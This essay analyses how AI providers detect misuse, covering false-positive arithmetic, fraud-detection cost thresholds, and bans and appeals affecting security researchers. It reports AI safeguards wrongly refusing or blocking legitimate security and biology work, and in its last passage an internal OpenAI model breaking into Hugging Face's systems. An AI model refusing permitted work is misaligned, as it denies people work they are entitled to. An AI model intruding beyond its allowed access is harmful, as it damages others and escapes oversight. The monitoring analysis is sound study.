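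A likelihood ratio of 45 is demanding but not implausible. To reach it, a process that caught 90% of attackers would have to flag at most 2% of researchers.

### Which assumptions matter

Nobody outside the companies knows the real numbers of attackers and researchers. To show how the results depend on the assumptions, each row below changes one assumption in the three-group example and keeps the others.

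| Change | Precision before review | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 35% |
| 10,000 attackers instead of 1,000 | 41% | 84% |
| 100 attackers | 0.7% | 5% |
| 50,000 researchers instead of 5,000 | 2.2% | 5% |
| Monitor flags 0.01% of ordinary users instead of 0.1% | 18% | 36% |
| Monitor flags 10% of researchers instead of 60% | 7.9% | 71% |
| Reviewers uphold 10% of researchers' flags instead of 50% | 6.5% | 68% |

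The number of attackers, which the provider can't control, matters most. If there were 10,000 attackers, the same system would be right more than four times in five. Researchers would still have a 30% chance of having a flag upheld, because their false positive rate doesn't depend on the number of attackers. A system can therefore have high precision overall and still wrongly uphold flags against a large share of a small group.

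The rows about ordinary users and researchers are the most useful for a company deciding what to improve. Cutting false flags on ordinary users to a tenth almost triples precision before review but barely changes it afterwards, because reviewers were already clearing most of those users. Cutting false flags on researchers to a sixth barely changes precision before review but doubles it afterwards. A company that measured only precision before review would probably focus on ordinary users, even though reducing false flags on researchers would improve the final results more.

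### How flags accumulate

So far the calculations have treated each account as receiving one judgement. A monitor that checks every request can make many mistakes about the same person. If each harmless request has an independent chance p of a flag, the chance of at least one flag in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies the same calculation to AI agents. With a 5% false alarm rate per opportunity, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten opportunities and 64% over twenty. A provider that reports a low error rate per request may still flag a large share of its active users.

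Researchers are more likely to be flagged by mistake because their requests have a higher error rate and they may send more of them. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one flag would grow as follows at the Gemini probe's error rates for ordinary coding requests and short security requests.

| Harmless requests | Coding | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 7% | 50% |
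| 50 | 30% | 97% |

Errors are rarely independent, because each person tends to ask about similar things. Gao shows that, without independence, the chance of at least one flag can be anywhere from p to n × p, capped at 100%. At the lower extreme, the same 6.7% of security users would receive all the flags.

The Iris results suggest something in between. At the main threshold, the probe flagged 0.8% of the chunks in wholly benign conversations and 5.44% of the conversations themselves. These conversations averaged roughly 13 scored chunks. If they had all been that length and the errors had been independent, the probe would have flagged about 10% of them. Differences in length may explain part of the gap, but the errors probably also cluster in certain conversations.

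When false alarms cluster, they affect fewer researchers but affect each of them more often, as in the early impostor tests, where false alarms came in runs.

### How to find rare attackers anyway

Low base rates make detection hard, but a monitor can still find rare attackers if they behave differently enough from everyone else. In *HIDBench* (2026), language models searched records of computer activity for signs of intrusion. On one dataset, their average precision was 89.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.008%. The models did well because the attacks in that dataset were easy to distinguish from normal activity. Results were worse on more complex datasets.

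Requiring several flags before acting is a simple way to protect ordinary users. If a user sends 1,000 harmless requests and the false positive rate is 0.1%, the chance of at least one flag is 63%, but the chance of at least five is about 0.4%. An attacker who sends 20 harmful requests, each with a 90% chance of detection, would almost certainly get at least five.

The same rule gives researchers little protection. If each short security request has a 6.7% chance of a mistaken flag and the errors are independent, someone who sends 100 of them has an 81% chance of getting at least five flags. Repeated flags show that a user's work regularly resembles misuse, but a penetration tester's work does too, so later flags add little evidence of malice beyond the first.

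Telling researchers apart from attackers takes different kinds of evidence whose errors have different causes. Two independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 7, would have a combined ratio of 49, which is enough for 90% precision in the example. A stolen payment card or a ransom demand could easily have a ratio higher than 7.

A provider can also raise the base rate among the accounts it examines by running its slower, more careful monitor only on those that ask about cybersecurity. This can filter out ordinary users, but it leaves in most researchers, who ask about cybersecurity too. Even if targeting removed every ordinary user from the example, the monitor would flag 900 attackers and 3,000 researchers, a precision of 23%.

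A rule works better when it targets conduct that researchers rarely engage in. Suppose a rule covers only attempts to extort a victim, and flags 30% of attackers and 0.5% of researchers. It would flag 300 attackers and 25 researchers, so 92% of its flags within those two groups would be right, but it would miss 700 attackers. The detector for one kind of theft in the corporate insider study involved the same trade-off.

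Human review can greatly raise precision, as the three-group example shows, but only if the reviewers stay attentive. In the example, they would see about 14 innocent accounts for every attacker. If they reacted as Axelsson feared, they would start dismissing flags too quickly and uphold fewer than the assumed 95% of correct ones.

### The figures that are missing

Providers publish large enforcement totals, but these can't be used as base rates. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. The bans also cover terms-of-service breaches and use from unsupported regions, so many of these accounts may have nothing to do with attacks. The totals also don't show whether the increase came from more abuse, better detection or stricter enforcement.

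Successful appeals reveal some mistaken bans. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 successful appeals for the second half of 2024. Anthropic itself thus judged at least 1,500 bans to be wrong. The true number could be much higher, because there were only about 3% as many appeals as bans.

To calculate how often a flag points to an attacker, an outsider would need to know how many accounts the provider examined, how many it flagged at each stage, and what reviewers decided. To judge the effect on researchers, the outsider would also need the false positive rate among known researchers. No major provider seems to publish all of these figures, and occasional averages, such as the one Anthropic gave for Fable 5's safeguards, can't replace them.

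Providers themselves may not know the number of attackers, since estimating a rare event has its own base-rate problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes how a platform can take a sample of content, have a language model label it and estimate how common violations are. If the true rate is 0.1% and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items, about half of the violations it finds will be false. A standard correction is

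true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

where r is the labeller's detection rate and f is its false positive rate. But the correction is only as good as the estimate of f. With a detection rate of 90%, a platform that believed f was 0.1% when it was really 0.15% would still overestimate the number of violations by more than half.

In the three-group example, the monitor misses 100 attackers among nearly 10 million unflagged accounts, so reviewers checking those accounts at random would have to go through about 100,000 to find one.

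The false positive rate among researchers is far easier to measure, because the provider doesn't have to find any attackers. It needs only a representative sample of known researchers and a count of how many its system flags. Gao uses a standard calculation for how many harmless cases are needed to support a claimed false positive rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 independent cases with no false positives. Showing that it is at most 2%, as the example requires, takes at least 149 researchers, none of them flagged.

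## Where to set the threshold: lessons from fraud detection

Suppose a provider estimates that an account has a 5% chance of belonging to an attacker. Whether it should act depends on how much harm it would do by acting against a legitimate user, and how much harm an attacker would do if left alone. Banks face the same choice when a payment looks suspicious. They can put a price on most of their mistakes, so fraud detection is a good example of how the harm from each kind of mistake should affect a threshold.

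### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the user is an attacker, W the cost of wrongly acting against a legitimate user, and M the cost of missing an attacker. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, since it does damage only if the user is legitimate. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p > W / (W + M)

If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a wrong action, the provider should act when the probability of abuse exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. If a miss does 10 times as much harm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

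With a 1% threshold, the provider would act against about 99 legitimate users for every attacker among the borderline cases, and this would still do no more harm than acting against none of them. A provider that wants to be 90% sure before it acts is behaving as if a wrong action did nine times as much harm as a missed attacker.

The rule is harsh on researchers. In the earlier example with 5,000 researchers and 1,000 attackers, about 17% of the accounts belonged to attackers. That is above both thresholds, so a provider that couldn't tell the two groups apart should act against every account. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrong action, the provider should leave an account alone only if it has evidence at least 20 times as common among researchers as among attackers.

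The right balance can differ even within one company. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) describes two opposite choices at Google. When someone asks to recover a lost account, letting in a hacker is worse than turning away the owner, so the classifier should reject uncertain cases. Gmail users, however, would rather delete some spam than lose an important email. Google therefore set the spam filter to misfile only 0.05% of good emails, even though this lets through 0.1% of spam.

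The formula also assumes that acting prevents all of the harm. If acting prevents only a share e, perhaps because the attacker can switch to another model, the threshold becomes W / (W + eM). If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a wrong action and e is 10%, the threshold rises from 1% to 9%. This supports Anthropic's practice of being more lenient about vulnerabilities that other tools can find.

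### How banks score payments

Banks usually combine hand-written rules with statistical models, according to the *Annual Report 2024* (2025) of the Observatory for the Security of Payment Means, a French body attached to the central bank. A rule might flag a payment far above the customer's usual amounts, or a new account that receives money from many sources and then withdraws it in cash. Staff can easily see why a rule fired, and they can lift it if a customer says they are going abroad. The statistical models learn from past fraud and can catch more complicated patterns. In one company's data, feeding the results of the rules into the models raised their F1 score from 40% to 60%.

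Fraud is rare. It made up 0.0337% of French card transactions in 2023, or about one in 3,000, and the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports a rate of about one in 10,000 payments. Developers sometimes remove legitimate payments from the training data so that fraud makes up enough of it for a model to learn from. The Observatory for the Security of Payment Means warns that the model may fail to recognize some kinds of legitimate payment and raise too many false alerts. A misuse classifier could fail in the same way if its training data included no legitimate model testers.

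A bank can only use as many alerts as its investigators can review. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* reports on a detection model that the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England tested on simulated data for 1.8 million bank accounts. Of the 500 accounts the model scored highest, 5% were false positives. When it flagged enough accounts to catch 51% of the criminal ones, 73% of its flags were wrong. A small team would do better to investigate only the top 500, even though it would miss most of the criminal accounts.

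*Intrusion Prevention in Information Systems* (Yue and Çakanyildirim, 2007) argues for choosing a detector's settings together with the policy on which alarms to investigate, because the settings determine how many alarms there are. If an AI provider makes its classifier more sensitive without hiring more reviewers, its existing reviewers may make worse decisions.

### What false positives cost

In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017), Wedge, Kanter and colleagues used data from BBVA, a Spanish bank, to estimate the cost of false alarms and missed fraud. Their model used each card's history, such as its average payment and the number of countries where the customer had used it, while BBVA's existing system used only the details of the current payment. They set their model to catch at least 89% of fraud, then compared the costs on 1.85 million transactions. In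 a second version, they multiplied each payment's fraud score by its amount before setting the threshold.

| System | Legitimate payments flagged | Cost of these | Frauds missed | Cost of these | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | €319,000 | 4,741 | €125,000 | €445,000 |
| New model | 53,592 | €39,000 | 5,247 | €639,000 | €678,000 |
| New model, weighted by amount | 133,254 | €184,000 | 4,729 | €72,000 | €255,000 |

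The first version of the new model raised precision from 12% to 41%, but it cost the bank more than the old system because it missed larger frauds. Weighting by amount added about 80,000 false positives but cut the total cost by more than 60%. A provider that judges its monitor only by the number of mistakes could similarly prefer one that rarely flags legitimate users but misses the most dangerous ones.

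These precision figures are higher than the same system would achieve on ordinary traffic. Wedge and colleagues tested only on cards that had at least one fraud, so about 2.3% of the payments were fraudulent, a far larger share than usual.

The result also depends on whose losses count. The researchers assumed that half of the wrongly blocked sales would not go through on the bank's card, losing the bank its 1.75% fee. A false positive therefore cost the bank an average of about 0.9% of the payment, while a missed fraud cost it the full amount. Under the cost rule, the bank should block a payment if the chance of fraud is above about 0.9%. But merchants also lose money when sales are wrongly blocked. If they make a 20% profit on each sale, counting their losses would raise the threshold to about 10%. A bank that considers only its own costs will therefore block many payments that it would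 let through if it had to compensate merchants.

AI providers have a similar incentive. A company that wrongly blocks a security researcher may lose a subscription and some goodwill, but most of the harm falls on the people whose software stays vulnerable.

More recent estimates of wrongly blocked payments tend to come from businesses with an interest in the answer. *The Smart Approval Advantage* (Datos Insights, 2026) estimates that these blocks cost the card industry $213 billion worldwide in 2025. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) reports that payment fraud in the European Economic Area totaled €4.2 billion in 2024. The two figures cover different regions and count different things, so they don't give a ratio, but they suggest that false positives are a large part of the total cost.

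The UK has made missed fraud more expensive for banks. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse customers whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per case. By the end of 2025, payment firms had paid back £243 million, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). An evaluation reported in Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) found that the requirement gave firms a stronger incentive to invest in prevention.

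Some legitimate customers may have had payments blocked or delayed as a result. Payment Expert's *UK banks blocking crypto payments* (2026) cites an industry survey in which banks blocked or delayed about 40% of cryptocurrency transactions. The survey comes from a lobby group, some of those payments were surely scams, and banks had other reasons to distrust crypto. Still, the cost rule predicts this pattern, because raising M without raising W lowers the threshold. A law that made AI providers liable for missed misuse, but not for wrongful blocks, would probably make them stricter with researchers.

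### Asking for confirmation

Banks have options between approving a payment and refusing it. For a risky payment, a bank can use a step-up check, which asks the customer for further proof of identity, such as a fingerprint or a code sent to their phone. The check takes an honest customer a few seconds, so it is justified at a much lower probability of fraud than a refusal would be.

The law requires strong authentication of this kind for many payments within the European Economic Area. The EBA reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area, where merchants often don't use this authentication. Those merchants may be riskier for other reasons too, so authentication probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

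The checks confirm who is paying, so they do little to stop scams where the criminal persuades the real customer to pay. In 2024, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers, mainly because of such scams. Similarly, an AI provider that asks for a second proof of identity should expose a thief using a stolen API key, but an attacker using their own account would pass the check.

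A bank can also hold a payment while it investigates. Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay some payments by up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer, as CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)* explains. The FCA's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024) says the policy aims to give firms more time while limiting the effect on legitimate payments. The bank doesn't send the money during the delay, so investigating takes time but doesn't increase the loss.

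### When to wait for more evidence

In computer security, waiting is riskier because the suspect may still be inside the network. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies how long a firm should wait after an alarm before acting, and derives the best waiting time from expected current and future costs. Because this method is hard to apply in practice, the paper also proposes a simpler "myopic" policy. In simulations, it did better than two common alternatives: a Bayes policy, and m-strike policies, under which the firm acts after a fixed number of alarms.

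A simplified calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose that waiting one day would settle whether the user is an attacker, and that an attacker would do an amount of harm h during that day. Waiting has an expected cost of p × h and acting now has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, so the provider should wait as long as

p < W / (W + h)

This is the cost rule applied to the harm done during the wait instead of the total harm. Take a user with a 5% chance of being an attacker, where missing an attacker does 100 times as much harm as a wrong ban. If the provider couldn't wait for more evidence, it should ban the user. But if an attacker would do only 2% of the total harm in the first day, the threshold for acting immediately is 33%, so the provider should wait. If an attacker could do half of the harm in that day, the threshold is about 2%, so it should act at once. Real evidence rarely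 settles the question in a day, so the case for waiting is usually weaker than this example suggests.

Waiting works for misuse that builds up slowly, such as a scam operation that needs weeks of messages. It is too dangerous when one answer could supply the missing step for a weapon, or when an agent could destroy a company's records within seconds. A provider can then hold the answer while it checks, as banks do with payments. OpenAI's probe pauses responses this way, but the pause is far too short for a human to investigate the account.

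A provider can also watch a suspicious user more closely while it waits. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) compared waiting policies, which keep the detector's settings fixed, with policies that adjust them as evidence changes, and found that adjusting them reduced costs significantly. OpenAI's temporary extra checks on accounts with many risky requests follow a similar idea.

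Early intervention isn't always best, even with perfect evidence. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) presents a model in which responding midway through an intrusion is sometimes worse in the long run than occasionally resetting the system to a safe state. The result depends on how attacks develop and how well the responses work. An AI provider can't reset a user to a safe state, but it can sometimes repair a safeguard for everyone instead of pursuing each account that tests it.

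### Matching the response to the probability

If several responses are available, each can have its own threshold. Hammar (2022) models intrusion prevention as a series of decisions about when to take each defensive action, and finds that, under certain conditions, the best policy has several nested thresholds. An AI provider should require less evidence for milder responses.

The next table uses invented costs on a scale where an undisturbed attacker does 100 units of harm. A provider should move to the next response when

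p > extra cost / (extra cost + extra harm prevented)

where the extra cost falls on a legitimate user, and both quantities are measured against the response in the row above.

| Response | Cost to a legitimate user | Harm prevented if the user is an attacker | Use above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
| Weaker model | 1 | 60 | 1.8% |
| Blocked request | 3 | 75 | 12% |
| Banned account | 30 | 95 | 57% |

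An account from the mixed group of researchers and attackers has a 17% chance of belonging to an attacker, so the provider would block its risky requests but let it keep its access. To justify a ban, the provider would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7.

If the provider could only ban accounts or leave them alone, its threshold for a ban would be 30 / (30 + 95), or 24%, so it should leave an account at 17% alone. The milder responses therefore help stop attackers as well as spare researchers.

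Claude Fable 5, for example, routed some requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and Anthropic told users whenever this happened. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls this fallback a far better experience than a refusal. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Routing therefore withholds the most dangerous help while giving most people a useful answer.

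How much a user loses depends on what they need. A student with a question about cells loses little, while a scientist who needs Fable 5's full ability may get nothing useful. It also depends on the user's software. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that API customers got a refusal unless they had set up the fallback on every request. Resending the request triggered the same block because the flagged content was still in the conversation.

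Anthropic's newer models respond differently to different risks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and 5.5 pass risky cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 but block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic also charges for some refusals to disrupt coordinated attacks, but only in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest. Cybersecurity isn't one of them, so users don't pay for a cybersecurity request that the classifiers block before any output.

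Users should also be able to see when a safeguard acts on their request. An alignment researcher who doesn't know a safeguard has intervened may draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment, and can't report a mistaken flag. Fable 5's safeguards on developing advanced language models were initially hidden. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces the company's announcement that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 instead.

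### Caution in biology and its costs

Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology on Fable 5 at launch makes sense under the cost rule if M is enormous. Anthropic found that the model outperformed experts on some very complex biological tasks and could give someone building a weapon significant help they couldn't find elsewhere, and it judged that the result could be catastrophic. If a miss does a million times as much harm as a wrong fallback, the provider should act even when the probability of misuse is one in a million, which could cover nearly every question about biology.

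The company also had a practical reason, which was that building a better biology classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Releasing the model early with a crude classifier gave everyone outside biology access sooner, and biologists could still use the weaker model. The August update mainly unblocked everyday health and educational questions. Anthropic still blocked dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

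The opposing argument is that blocking legitimate work also reduces safety. Scientists grow dangerous viruses to make live vaccines, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. In cybersecurity, a blocked defender may leave open a hole that an attacker later uses. These losses belong in W and can raise the threshold. Suppose that a miss causes 100 units of harm and a wrong block causes 1 unit through inconvenience. If one blocked researcher in 20 would have prevented as much harm as one successful attack causes, W rises from 1 to 6 and the threshold from 1% to about 6%.

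Caution can also make the model itself harder to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8.

The strength of the argument depends on who can find a substitute. If researchers can do the same work with Opus 4.8 and attackers can't, strict blocking is effective and does little harm to research. If attackers switch to another capable model while researchers follow the rules and wait, blocking mostly harms defence. Anthropic's explanation of its biology safeguards doesn't estimate either effect. Anthropic's caution is easier to defend as a temporary measure at launch than as a permanent policy, because the lost research adds up over time.

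### Where the comparison with banks fails

Banks often learn whether they judged a payment correctly. Customers report payments they don't recognize, which the bank may then reverse (a chargeback), and they can confirm that a blocked payment was theirs. This feedback gives banks many confirmed cases to learn from, though it is imperfect. Wedge and colleagues could match only 91% of the reports of fraudulent card use to a transaction, and some customers dispute payments they did make.

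The BIS Innovation Hub's simulation study suggests that past cases are valuable for training. Models trained on them found 39% of the criminal accounts. Models that looked only for unusual behaviour flagged the same number of accounts but found 6% of the criminal ones, and more than nine in ten of their flags were wrong.

AI providers seldom get comparable feedback. The victim of a cyberattack usually doesn't know which model the attacker used, if any. When a provider blocks a request, it can't observe what the user would have done with the answer. Users can report a mistaken block, but an attacker can send the same report a researcher would. A classifier trained on a provider's past bans may repeat the provider's mistakes.

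Without reliable feedback, a provider will also struggle to interpret changes in its results. Precision falls when fraud becomes rarer, so the Observatory for the Security of Payment Means advises against abandoning a model just because its precision has fallen. A bank can look for the cause of the drop by checking later fraud reports, but an AI provider may not know whether attackers have left or have found a way to avoid detection.

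The other major difference is how well losses can be estimated. The loss from a fraudulent payment is usually limited to its amount, and a bank can estimate the average from thousands of past cases. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics, so an AI company has to guess how much harm a missed case would cause, and the threshold depends heavily on that guess.

| Cost of a miss compared with a wrong action | Act above |
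|---|---|
| 10 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 1% |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% |

No monitor can reliably estimate probabilities as small as those in the last row. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million users in a group are attackers, a provider would need about three million independent cases in which it knew the user's intent and found no attackers. Some groups, such as virologists, probably don't have three million members. For the most severe harms, the provider therefore has to use expert judgement about what the model could enable when deciding which topics are too dangerous to leave open.

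## What happens to researchers who are flagged

The cost rule depends on W, the harm a provider does by acting against a legitimate user. Nobody has measured W for researchers, but several have publicly described what happened to them. These accounts are mostly one-sided because the providers say little.

### Blocked requests and closed accounts

In April 2026, security researchers found that Claude Code had started refusing work it had done days earlier. Tim Becker tried to resume several sessions of exploit development and got the same error each time, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb. Even a simple follow-up message could fail if Claude flagged an earlier part of the conversation as a violation, so researchers had to start over. One user reported that Claude Code's agents failed when they came across security-related content in a codebase. Anthropic acknowledged on its help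 page that its new protections might block legitimate defensive work, and offered a form for requesting an exemption. It was unclear how long approval took or how many people the change affected.

Becker argued that the blocks mainly affect defenders, because serious attackers run models on their own machines and wouldn't reveal a valuable unknown flaw to Anthropic. That is too strong, since Anthropic has caught a Russian espionage group and hundreds of other attackers using Claude. He may be right about the most careful attackers, whom Anthropic would never see.

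A ban is usually worse for a researcher than a block. In October 2026, a security researcher who posts as log4j used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to reverse engineer a Samsung television (work out how its software functions without the source code). *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that OpenAI banned the account for "cyber abuse". Log4j said the ban cost about $500, and that the work was all local and never involved finding or exploiting vulnerabilities.

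Three days after log4j announced the ban, Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote that such blocks were "mostly accidental" and came from "difficult decision boundaries". He added that OpenAI does not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex. Eleven days after the ban, OpenAI restored the account and apologised by email for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). The email did not mention reverse engineering. It is unclear whether log4j won an ordinary appeal or benefited from the publicity, which matters for researchers with fewer followers.

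*Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab.io, 2026) describes a user who lost a four-year-old account after trying the same kind of work, and a developer who received a "Cyber Abuse" warning after a security review of their own code. As of 10 November, OpenAI had not said how many accounts it had restricted by mistake.

Koebler sees the restrictions as AI companies protecting device manufacturers from their own customers. OpenAI's apology fits Gogineni's explanation better, at least in log4j's case. Claude Code users reported refusals rather than bans. Some of those refusals may be deliberate, since Anthropic has confirmed that it blocks attempts to clone games, according to 凤凰网.

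The case closest to alignment research comes from a post on OpenAI's forum, *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*. A PhD candidate in language model security was studying how to reduce sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) when OpenAI closed the candidate's account for "cyber abuse". The candidate says that a human specialist then read the research logs and wrote that OpenAI had "incorrectly issued a warning". But the account stayed locked, along with more than two years of conversations and some prepaid credit. The candidate blames an automated "final decision" made before the human review, but this is only a guess. OpenAI's support staff promised to investigate and closed the thread, so the outcome is not public.

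Midjourney, which makes an image generator, seems to have banned people for a different reason. Reid Southen, an artist, showed that its model would reproduce copyrighted film images with almost no effort. Gary Marcus, who wrote about the findings with him, says the company "retaliated" the same day. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly without warning or justification. It adds that such suspensions come without refunds and soon cost hundreds of dollars, and that opening a new account is hard because the company also bans credit cards and email addresses.

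Tim Boucher, another Midjourney user, says the company deleted his account less than 24 hours after an article was published about an exploit he had discovered. He told the Daily Dot that he found it by accident while asking for pictures of a "dystopian resort". According to The Debrief, he asked Midjourney for a refund, his images, the data it held on him and the reason for the ban. Midjourney had not replied to him or the journalists when The Debrief's article appeared.

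Southen and Boucher had both publicized their findings. If Midjourney banned them because of the publicity, better detection would not have helped, since the company already knew what they were doing.

### How an appeal works

Anthropic and OpenAI both let banned users ask for a review. The steps below come from Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* and OpenAI's help pages.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
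|---|---|---|
| Appealing a ban | Log in to claude.ai with the banned account and fill in the form there | Use the link in the notification email, or an online form if the email is unavailable |
| Appealing a warning | Email the details to Anthropic | Use the link in the notification email or the online form |
| If an organisation loses access | A member can click "Request a review" | Include the organisation's ID in the appeal |
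| Who decides | Anthropic's Safeguards team | An OpenAI team |
| Deadline for a decision | None given | None given |

Anthropic warns that it is currently replying more slowly than normal. Banned users can delete their accounts and export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. Anthropic bases warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account, so one tester could presumably get a whole company warned.

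The outcome of a failed appeal at OpenAI is less predictable. In one forum thread, *Account Deactivated*, a user reported an automated rejection, and OpenAI's support staff suggested appealing again but could not say how long that would take. In another thread with the same title, a user said OpenAI had first called the deactivation a mistake and promised to restore access. While the account was still closed, OpenAI told the user that it was upholding a "warning" and would consider no further appeals.

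In its instructions, OpenAI asks for "any relevant context" about how the person used the account. Most of the other details it requests concern stolen accounts and unrecognised card charges. Those details help when a thief has used someone's API key, but a penetration tester needs to prove permission. The best evidence would be a contract that names the client's systems and the test dates. A model tester could offer a research plan or earlier publications. A researcher told only that the violation was "cyber abuse" also has to guess which session to explain.

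The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of covered services a right to complain to the company and to take some disputes to an outside body. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT and several related services as covered. It does not list the API or Codex, which many security researchers use.

Outside reviewers also need to see what the user did. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and social media platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) found that in the vast majority of account suspension cases, platforms could not or would not supply the content the Centre needed to judge the decision. This problem would probably be worse for an outside reviewer of AI bans, since prompts are private and a provider with zero data retention may have nothing to hand over.

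### What the appeal figures can't show

The most useful public counts come from Anthropic, which publishes them every six months.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

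Users appealed only about 5% of bans in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), when the appeal rate was highest. Anthropic reversed 1,500 bans in the second half of 2024, or 4.2% of those that users appealed, 1,700 (3.3%) in the second half of 2025, and 42,000 (10.6%) in the first half of 2026. Between the last two periods, reversals rose about 25-fold while bans rose about eightfold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become better at finding them, or more of the bans may have been easy to correct, such as those based on a wrong guess about a user's location.

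OpenAI's figures are harder to use. The headline numbers on its *Trust & transparency* page cover government requests and child safety reports and include no total for bans or appeals. Its separate EU data files include complaints, but they count some warnings as suspensions and can record several actions against one piece of content.

The reversal rate is the share of appeals that succeed, so it doesn't measure how often a provider bans legitimate users. It can be far from the false positive rate, as the invented platform with 1,000 attackers and 5,000 researchers shows. If the provider banned every account whose flag the reviewers upheld, it would ban 855 attackers and about 1,600 legitimate users.

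Suppose that 10% of wrongly banned users and 5% of banned attackers appeal, producing 160 and 43 appeals respectively. If reviewers reject every attacker but recognise only a tenth of the legitimate users who appeal, they will reverse 16 bans, or 8% of the appeals. If they recognise half of those legitimate users, the reversal rate is 39%. In both cases, the provider banned 30% of the researchers on its platform. The system with the higher reversal rate looks worse in a transparency report, even though it treats researchers better.

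The absence of an appeal is also poor evidence of whether a flagged user is a researcher or a malicious user. Resellers with thousands of fake accounts have little reason to defend each one, but some researchers will have opened a new account or switched to another model instead of appealing, and others may not have thought an appeal worth the effort.

Reviewers often lack the evidence needed to correct a mistake. The European Commission reports that online platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally since the Digital Services Act took effect. Many of those decisions presumably concerned a post or a picture, which a second reviewer can judge against the rules. But an AI provider's reviewer can reread a conversation about exploits and still not know whether the user's client agreed to a security test. When the reviewer can't tell, the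 ban will probably stand and count as correct in the statistics. An attacker with a convincing story can also win an appeal, so some reversals may be mistakes.

### Research that people avoid

Bans also affect researchers who are never banned. Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 researchers in AI, security and law, knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney had suspended the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, and noted that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

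Their evidence that research was discouraged comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Researchers described waiting for someone else to try a method first, and choosing milder problems, such as flaws in text rather than in more disturbing images. Some shared their findings only with close contacts. Many preferred to attack Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without risking an account ban.

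Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this sample is skewed because it leaves out everyone the risks had put off completely. The sample is good evidence that fear of suspension changes what researchers do, but it doesn't measure how much research has been lost.

Researchers are still moving to local models. Matt Brown, a penetration tester who uses AI to study household devices, is buying hardware to run models himself. He says the large companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model", according to VPNLab.io. He recently used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor.

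Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made a similar switch after an internal OpenAI model broke into its systems. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with Claude, but the safeguards treated the attacker's code and logs as an attack in progress and blocked many requests, 凤凰网 reports. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and used it to decode the attacker's encrypted files and help reconstruct about 17,000 actions.

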